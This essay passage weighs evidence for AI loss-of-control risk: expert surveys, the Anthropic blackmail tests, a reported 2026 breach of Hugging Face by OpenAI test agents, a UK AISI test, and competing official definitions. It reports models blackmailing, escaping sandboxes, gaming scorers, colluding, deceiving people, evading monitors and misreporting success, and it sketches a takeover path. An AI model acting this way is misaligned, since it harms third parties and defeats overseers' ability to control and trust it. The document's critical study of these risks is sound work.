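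But critics have interests too. In his appeal, Bengio also invites researchers to join organizations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and mentions more than $200 million in new support from Canada and Germany. He doesn't answer to shareholders, but LawZero will raise money and hire people more easily if the public shares his fears. It's hard to find an expert on advanced AI who has no stake in what the public thinks of it.

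### What experts can settle

Appeals to experts are enough to show that the question deserves attention. If thousands of researchers say there's at least a small chance of extinction, and some of those closest to the technology think the chance is large, it would be foolish to dismiss the idea as science fiction. A short case can honestly use expert concern to answer the claim that only cranks worry about AI. Whether the public finds this persuasive is a separate question.

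We can't tell from experts' overall estimates which premise is true, because people can reach the same number for different reasons. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence in the next decade and a 50 percent chance that it would kill us. Ben thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that it would kill us. Both put the risk at 10 percent and sign the same letter, even though they disagree about both premises. If they then became certain that superintelligence was coming, Ana's estimate would rise to 50 percent and Ben's only to 20.

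It is even harder to infer people's reasons from their opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone might favor this because they fear extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, or because they think governments need time to catch up.

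Asking experts about each premise separately, as Field did, is more informative. Fifty-one percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that we can always just turn them off. Only 27 percent thought that existing methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. That view has become much easier to defend since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics. The experts are divided on the premises about goals and control, so anyone who wants to know whether those premises are true has to look at the reasons for and against them.

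## Short cases built on the misbehavior of current models

Since 2025, people who warn about AI have been able to cite a growing number of real incidents in which a model lied, cheated or attacked someone. The short case built on these incidents is that a model did something bad that nobody asked for and models are getting more capable, so a later model will do something catastrophic. An incident, unlike a list of signatures, gives skeptics something to investigate.

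The conclusion doesn't follow from the incident alone. A toddler who bites other children will be far stronger in fifteen years, but we don't expect a violent adult. Most toddlers stop biting, parents correct many of the others, and a bite over a toy has little in common with a planned assault. The argument about AI needs four hidden premises to rule out similar reassurances:

- The behavior came from the model's own tendencies, and the test didn't produce it.
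- The tendency will persist or grow as models become more capable.
- Developers' fixes won't keep pace.
- Small failures are of the same kind as catastrophic ones.

Researchers distinguish a model's *capability*, what it is able to do, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do unprompted. Any locksmith is able to burgle a house, for example, but very few want to. An incident always shows that the model is capable of the behavior, but whether it also shows a propensity depends on how the incident came about.

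### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic tested how leading models would behave as office assistants in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read in the company's email that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the employee. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

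Critics attributed the result to the scenario. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged closing off other ways to reach the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. Like a crash test, the 96 percent figure therefore shows what happens under those conditions, but not how often they occur.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone after the show. The comparison is a good reason not to attribute the character's motives to the model, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a model, unlike an actor, may not know when its actions have real effects. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected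 it to the real internet. A model that is only playing a hacker can do real damage under those conditions.

Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, the experiments are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they seemed. A model that works out that blackmail serves its goal should do so more reliably as it gets better at planning, whereas a model that imitates evil AIs it has read about may stop once it has learned from better examples, however capable it becomes.

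Better training examples seem to have helped. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the test without blackmailing anyone. In the examples its researchers settled on, a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Because these examples differed from the test, the result suggests that the models learned something general.

A perfect score still can't show that the rate is zero. A model that blackmails in 0.3 percent of such situations has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without doing so (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). In a million real situations of the same kind, it would blackmail people about 3,000 times.

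*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of the same work, describes blackmail as one of several issues that surfaced when Anthropic assessed the Claude 4 models during training. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog covered a wider range of simulated workplaces and found new failures, such as agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

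### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. The models looked for ways to cheat, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated with one another without permission, and adopted one another's goals.

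Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. They also report that the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release, was not built to demonstrate bad behavior.

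OpenAI ran the test without several of the safeguards that protect its customers.

| Safeguard | During the test | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against high-risk hacking | Off on purpose, to measure the models' full ability | None reported |
| ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software | Not in use | They can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer |
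| Automatic review of the models' actions | Not in use | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on this test | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

People missed warnings too. An OpenAI team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

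The missing safeguards make the breach a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do for an ordinary customer. But their absence explains only why the breach wasn't prevented, not why the model attempted it.

The agents also went further than most cheating models, which fake a result and stop. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it, so many spent days trying to get around this check. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, even though the final goal was only to pass a test.

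People disagree about how to describe this. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for wrongly treating the problem as mostly prosaic. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) doubts that "rogue agency" is the right term, because the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. The reader may well be right, but a system like that could still be dangerous, as the paperclip maximizer thought experiment illustrates.

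Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says the agents were trying to trick the automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The breach is therefore weaker evidence of plotting against people than the word "rogue" suggests. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

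### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, agents in a British government test also began to target real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it deliberately makes the conditions permissive, giving models access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters.

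The institute ran the test 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute said it had never seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person. According to the technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the attempts failed and no harm is known to have resulted.

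One possible excuse is that the agent misunderstood the exercise. A model told to solve a hacking puzzle might treat everyone it meets online as part of the puzzle, including real people who have nothing to do with it.

The institute's description of the deception as unprompted doesn't establish whether the agent understood the situation, because an agent can deceive someone on its own initiative while believing that person is part of the game. If the agent did misunderstand, the incident is weaker evidence that it was willing to hurt people. The incident would still have been dangerous, because the malicious code was real and a less careful maintainer might have approved it.

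### The comparison with talking apes

A year before the British test, Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the same institute, published the strongest criticism of this kind of evidence. They compare research on AI *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". She may have invented a new phrase, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Her trainers, who raised her like a child, wrote down her most impressive moments but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

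The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to prove that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for the research collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. GPT-4 was widely reported to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle for it. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, but this is less well known. In another study, researchers counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent, although it might have been a bad move.

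They also object to frightening cover stories. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, the headline is that AI resists shutdown. But a model might waver in the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, and nobody would find that worrying.

Summerfield and colleagues object to weak evidence, but they take the risk seriously and accept that future models might scheme. They ask researchers to report how often a behavior occurs, compare it with a control condition, and be careful with words such as "pretending".

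Some of these objections don't apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a story that steered agents toward Hugging Face, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. According to the British institute, nobody prompted the deception in its test either. But both incidents began with instructions to hack something, so a critic could say that the models were following the spirit of their instructions too enthusiastically.

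The large numbers in the Hugging Face case are also easy to misinterpret. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They were reading each other's messages, so the attack was more like one group action than 700 independent ones. We can't infer that each agent would have decided to attack if it had been working alone.

Evidence from ordinary use is a better answer to the complaint about contrived tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 percent of the sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about as many. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Nobody had set up these sessions to produce bad behavior, and the study also counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

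Lists of incidents are less informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both deception and actions beyond what the agent was supposed to do. The list shows that this happens in many settings, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how often agents behaved well, and good behavior gets less attention. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

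### Whether newer models behave better

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the rate of blackmail fell from up to 96 percent in Claude Opus 4 to zero in later Claude models. Misbehavior therefore doesn't have to increase with ability, although people who argue from incidents expect it to persist or grow as models improve.

Models from different developers can also behave very differently on the same task. Summerfield and colleagues criticize the chess study but accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in it, trying to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, tried this in 8 percent. The two models differed in both ability and training, so these figures alone don't show why o3 cheated more often.

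Cheating is hard to track across model generations because a more capable model can more often do the task honestly and so has less need to cheat. OpenAI's agents caused the most trouble on tasks they couldn't solve. A low rate of cheating on manageable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave on an impossible one.

A model may also behave better only because it recognizes a test. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models distinguished transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, but warn that this doesn't show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself. Suppose an older model attacks in 10 percent of runs and a newer one in 4 percent. If the newer model recognizes half of the runs as tests and never attacks in those, it must attack in 8 percent of the others. Most of the apparent improvement would come from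 recognizing tests and would disappear whenever the model took the situation to be real. Researchers can separately examine the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but it might still suspect one.

Training can also increase misbehavior. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. Training had rewarded some of the cheating.

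Even if failure rates fall, the number of failures may rise. If models misbehave a tenth as often but people use them a hundred times as much, there will be ten times as many failures. Each failure may also do more harm, because a more capable agent with more access can do more before anyone notices.

OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing some training and requiring monitoring in many more of its tests and training runs. When one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff now have to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI made them after the breach, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

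The missed warnings are better evidence than anything the models did for the claim that fixes won't keep pace. Kraus found it hard to believe that the developers in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable would do no real safety testing. OpenAI did invest in safety and had monitoring that could have caught the breach, but the monitoring wasn't running on the test where it was needed.

### From cheating to catastrophe

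Cotra, one of the investigators of the breach, draws the boldest argument from it. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and bring more capable models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of how it develops AI, and eventually seize power from governments that depended on it.

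This sequence is useful because it shows what would still have to happen. The "50 percent" is harder to use, since nobody knows how much is left. A child who can swim across a pool is closer to swimming the English Channel than one who can't swim, but we can't say what fraction of the way there she is.

The agents were trying to pass a test, rather than to gain lasting control. Some ended their own runs early to get information for the others, even though this meant giving up their chance of passing. This behavior is very different from that of the model that blackmails someone to stay switched on, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, because ending a run could still serve the group's goal. It is more worrying in another way, because these agents put the group's aims ahead of what people had asked them to do.

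*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI seek power. It checks whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would carry over to the real world.

They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though none of it was strong. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves and survive on their own was contradictory. They counted the blackmail study, which tested 16 models, as weak evidence of self-preservation, because the models could protect their goal only by causing harm and might have been playing a role.

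The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so this cautious verdict probably doesn't come from a wish to play down the danger. The team also chose studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results. But the studies cover models only up to mid-2025 and don't include the breach or the British test, both of which would have made the evidence more realistic. The team also leaned against the claim that models understand their own situation, which was the only judgment that more lenient scoring would have reversed.

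None of the 19 studies did well at showing that its results would carry over to the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that this can't be fully fixed for the most dangerous behavior. No responsible researcher would give a model a real chance to take over a country's power grid to see whether it would. The lack of a catastrophic incident is therefore weak evidence that models wouldn't cause one, but it also means that people who predict a catastrophe have no direct evidence for it.

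The breach and the coding sessions are good evidence that models have harmful tendencies their makers didn't intend, though whether the breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The blackmail experiments add little. The evidence that these tendencies grow with capability is mixed, since later Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test, but more capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. The incidents also show that companies can miss warnings, though several of the problems proved fixable. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model that cheats to pass a test is the kind of system that would try to take power from people and keep it, so anyone who argues from them to catastrophe still has to give a separate reason to believe that it is.

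## "Loss of control" in government declarations and official reports

Whether the breach of Hugging Face was a loss of control depends on the definition. Governments and expert bodies have produced several, which differ on how bad the outcome must be to count. The phrase "loss of control" is a very short case for worrying about AI, and it doesn't mention deaths or machines with goals.

### Four summits

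Governments used wording close to "loss of control" when they met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They added that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". "Issues of control" could mean a chatbot that keeps giving legal advice after its owner forbids it, or a machine that overthrows its makers.

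The British hosts were blunter in their own account, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They reported that participants found loss of control particularly pressing, and counted it among "the most extreme risks of all". No other government had to sign the summary, but people have since attributed its language to the declaration. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library said the declaration had called for a better understanding of AI risks "including loss of control", and then quoted the sentence about issues of control.

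The idea became more specific in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Australian government's copy of the summit texts, includes a statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples included getting around safeguards, deceiving people and copying itself without permission, which testers could look for. The ministers also hoped to have proposals on how much risk would count as severe ready before the next summit. China didn't sign the statement, and the shorter declaration by national leaders the day before didn't mention control.

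At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments dropped the idea of loss of control. In the summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission praised the two earlier summits, but their passage on safety named only risks to the integrity of information and set no thresholds. A year later, about 90 countries and organizations endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The closest it comes to a passage on safety is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". As the think tank CEPA points out in *AI Summitry*, the New Delhi text contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

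Governments may be willing to sign almost any declaration with little enough substance. India delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). In the same article, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued that such wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

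The Paris summit doesn't fit this explanation. Its statement didn't mention control either, yet the United States and Britain refused to sign it, arguing that it would slow innovation and did too little about security, according to CEPA. The summits also had different purposes, since Britain's was about safety and India's was about economic benefits. Vague wording probably makes a sentence about control easier to sign, but four summits are too few to show how much easier.

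None of these declarations contains the words "loss of control". The phrase owes its official standing mostly to expert reports and to laws.

### Seven definitions

The best-known definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review that the Bletchley governments commissioned. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The governments therefore asked for the report without agreeing to its definitions.

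The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI has spread through the computers that run the world's power stations, and everyone knows that replacing all those computers would get rid of it. This meets the 2026 definition because replacing them would be ruinously expensive, but arguably not the 2025 definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control.

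*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer definition on the grounds that it covers only catastrophic and existential risks, but the wording also covers some lesser harms. If a general-purpose AI copied itself onto millions of computers and only played chess, we might never get rid of it, but it would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The paper is right that a permanent loss of control needn't mean extinction, since humanity might survive at the margins of a world it no longer ran.

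The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition, which concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, even if the loss is temporary.

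A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition. It would have the US Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss of control, which includes an AI system acting contrary to its instructions, going beyond its intended scope, or subverting attempts to shut it down. The list ends with a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If the condition about harm applies only to this last item, the definition covers a chatbot that answers in French when told to use English. If it applies to the whole list, the definition excludes a system that disables its off switch but hurts nobody.

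California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, doesn't define "loss of control". It requires developers to report loss of control as a "critical safety incident" when it causes death or bodily injury.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda written by scientists from companies, universities and government institutes. The 2025 edition applied "loss of control" to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control, but drops the mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also makes explicit that people can lose control by giving it away.

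| Text | What the AI must be able to do | Must the loss be permanent? | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Operate outside anyone's control | No, but there must be no clear way back | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Operate outside anyone's control | No, but the way back must be extremely costly if there is one | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Nothing in particular, if people can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down | No | Not in the definition itself |
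| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | As little as disobey an instruction | No | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Not stated | No | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Operate outside human control, with AGI as the example | No, but there must be no clear way back | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Operate outside human control, with or without resisting people | No, but there must be no clear way back | No |

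The last column reflects a disagreement about whether a loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues explain that most writers treat it as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. For example, a driver who falls asleep on an empty road has lost control of the car even if it rolls gently to a stop. Others consider the loss a harm in itself, because knowing that you no longer control something is distressing.

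### Three degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to bring order to the definitions by looking at the disasters people had in mind. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They then distinguished three degrees:

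- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. An AI coding tool deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of the systems that run hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
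- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none fell below the boundary, they argue that deviation shouldn't count as loss of control, even though the EU's definition, read literally, could include it. The Code also classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the European market, which a single deleted database doesn't have.

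Their main worry is that a loose definition will lead to false alarms. If officials announce a loss of control whenever an agent misbehaves, the public may come to see it as a frequent event that does little damage. The phrase already has modest meanings in other fields, such as a skid in the car industry or a departure from the planned flight path in aviation.

The warning is sensible, but a cost of $1.4 billion is a poor test of what deserves attention. When two airliners miss each other by fifty feet, investigators want to know why, even though there was no damage. Stix and colleagues recognize this when they say some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse.

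Their scale also contains less information than it seems to, because they used the same cost estimate for each scenario's severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. Every scenario therefore scores equally on both, and the scale has no place for something mild but permanent, like the AI that plays chess on everyone's computers. They also left human disempowerment out of the study as too uncertain. As a result, the clearest example of strict loss is extinction, and it isn't obvious how to classify a future in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions.

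### Systems that resist and people who let go

In *active* loss of control, an AI undermines the people in charge, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising control. The House of Lords Library, summarizing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, says this could happen because an AI's decisions are too fast or complicated to check, because people trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes organizations to automate more than they can oversee.

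A hypothetical bank lets an AI approve its loans. The AI does well, so the bank gradually dismisses its loan officers. Ten years later, nobody at the bank can judge whether a loan decision is good or make one without the AI. The bank has lost control of its lending, although the AI never disobeyed anyone.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and intelligence, and found signs that this kind of loss is already under way. As agents prove useful, their operators check them less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority without deciding to. Bollinger and colleagues think an agent would need abilities that AI hasn't fully demonstrated to escape and gather resources for itself, but not to go beyond its role inside an institution. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon's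 cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025, but decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Active loss of control requires most of the six premises behind "minds smarter than us that we cannot steer", including that AI will have lasting goals that conflict with ours and the ability to win. Passive loss of control requires only two premises: that people will hand over important decisions, and that they won't be able to take them back. The first of these is easy to believe, since some offices already rely on software that nobody there understands.

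This makes the phrase easy to misuse. A speaker can describe the bank, get listeners to agree that we are losing control of AI, and then conclude that AI may seize power. That is an equivocation, because the bank's experience gives us no reason to think the AI wants anything. Passive loss of control could make a later seizure of power easier, since people who have stopped checking an AI are less likely to notice what it is doing. But the speaker would still have to explain why the AI would try to seize power.

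### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that official and academic texts describe the loss of control without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

- being able to set goals, and to change them later
- a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it
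- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- helpers, human or machine, whose own goals fit well enough with yours

On this view, control over AI matters only because it helps us get what we want, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Airline passengers reach their destination without flying the plane, and a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if badly designed AI systems disrupted the food supply and nobody could fix it.

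Chin and colleagues have found a hidden premise in most of the official definitions. These definitions describe losing control of an AI *system*, but people fear losing control of their *future*, and texts often imply that the first leads to the second without explaining how. It does so only if the system can affect things we care about and we can't protect those things in some other way.

Their own definition, by contrast, covers too much. They accept that AI has long been able to cause loss of control in their sense. Even a drought would count, because it can stop people from reliably achieving their goals. A definition this broad is useless as a warning and works better as a reminder to ask who has lost control, and of what.

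### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The breach of July 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters.

| Definition | Was it a loss of control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | People had a clear way back, which was to stop the test |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Stopping the test was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
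| EU Code of Practice | Yes, read literally | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, though the effect on the European market was probably too small for a systemic risk |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, unless harm to humanity is required | The agents broke rules and went beyond the test's intended scope |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody is known to have died or been injured |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No | People had a clear way back |
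| Stix and colleagues | No, only a deviation | People contained it, assuming the damage was below $1.4 billion |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the two companies, no for humanity | OpenAI failed to contain its test and Hugging Face failed to protect its systems |

The claim that there was a clear way back rests partly on a mistake by OpenAI's staff. After the alarm in June, they decided that the test didn't need to stop, which suggests that they could have stopped it. The breach also had elements of active loss of control, since the agents got around restrictions, and of passive loss, since people missed the warnings.

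Under the strictest definitions, a company would have to report a loss of control only once it was irreversible, when the report would be too late to help anyone. The broadest definitions would produce too many reports. Under a literal reading of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the severe attempts to evade monitoring in the study of 8,600 coding sessions would count as roughly 170 losses of control, not counting the agents that merely ignored an instruction.

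It would be better to have a separate name for near misses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's executive summary of the 2026 consensus describes behavior that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. The breach clearly fits that description, and calling it an early warning avoids falsely implying that OpenAI had permanently lost control of its agents.

### What the experts say about likelihood

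The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't estimate the probability of loss of control. It says expert opinion on it "varies greatly", and describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extremely severe. To escape human control, an AI would have to be able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other things, and it would be more likely to use these abilities against us if it were misaligned. The report also warns that preparing could take a long time, so governments may have to start before they know how likely the danger is.

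Part of this is now out of date. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems weren't capable of undermining human control. By July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute was calling such abilities and behavior "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and OpenAI's agents had spent days working together to get around their restrictions. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident. Within weeks, whether that was still true depended on how "loss of control" was defined.

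People still disagree about the likelihood, as the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the expert panel's shows. The breach showed that agents will evade control under some conditions, which should make everyone somewhat more worried. But people regained control, so we can't infer from the breach how often they would fail to.

Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They want governments to keep monitoring the separate abilities an AI would need to escape control, and to improve definitions and measurements, since poor ones can lead to overreaction as easily as to neglect. Government bodies already differ in their priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

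### Who dies, and how

"Loss of control" doesn't specify whether anyone would die, or who or how, which helps officials raise the subject without sounding sensational. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, spoke of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said in the same speech, quoted by the House of Lords Library, that he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" us harm but could still cause it. A minister can agree with these statements without having an opinion about superintelligence.

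But we can learn very little from agreement about what anyone believes. One official may be thinking of a deleted database, another of a failed power grid and a third of extinction, and all three can honestly sign the same sentence. Official concern about control is therefore weaker evidence for catastrophe than the signatures on the 2023 statement, which at least mentioned extinction. Anyone who cites the Bletchley Declaration as proof that governments expect AI to wipe us out is using support for a modest claim to defend a bold one, as in a motte-and-bailey argument.

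Shared wording can still be useful when people want the same precautions for different reasons. All three officials have reason to want off switches that work and someone monitoring the agents. But the research organization RAND, which the British government commissioned to study how to respond to a loss of control, recommended that governments agree on a clear, shared definition. A declaration can do without one because it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything specific, but a law on reporting incidents needs one so that a company can decide whether to report, for example, a group of agents exchanging messages without permission.

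## Common objections and the standard replies

People tend to raise the same few objections to a phrase as short as "loss of control", though it leaves room for almost any. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, shows which objections Americans raised in 2023 to the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked whether they agreed with the sentence and why. It then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed, and one answer could count as several objections.

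| Objection | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is too limited to do harm, for example because it isn't conscious | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI isn't physical | 0.6% |

These percentages are of the people who disagreed, so those who expected AI to stay under our control made up only about 3 percent of the whole sample. The sample wasn't weighted to match the US population, and the reasons people gave may not be their real reasons for disagreeing.

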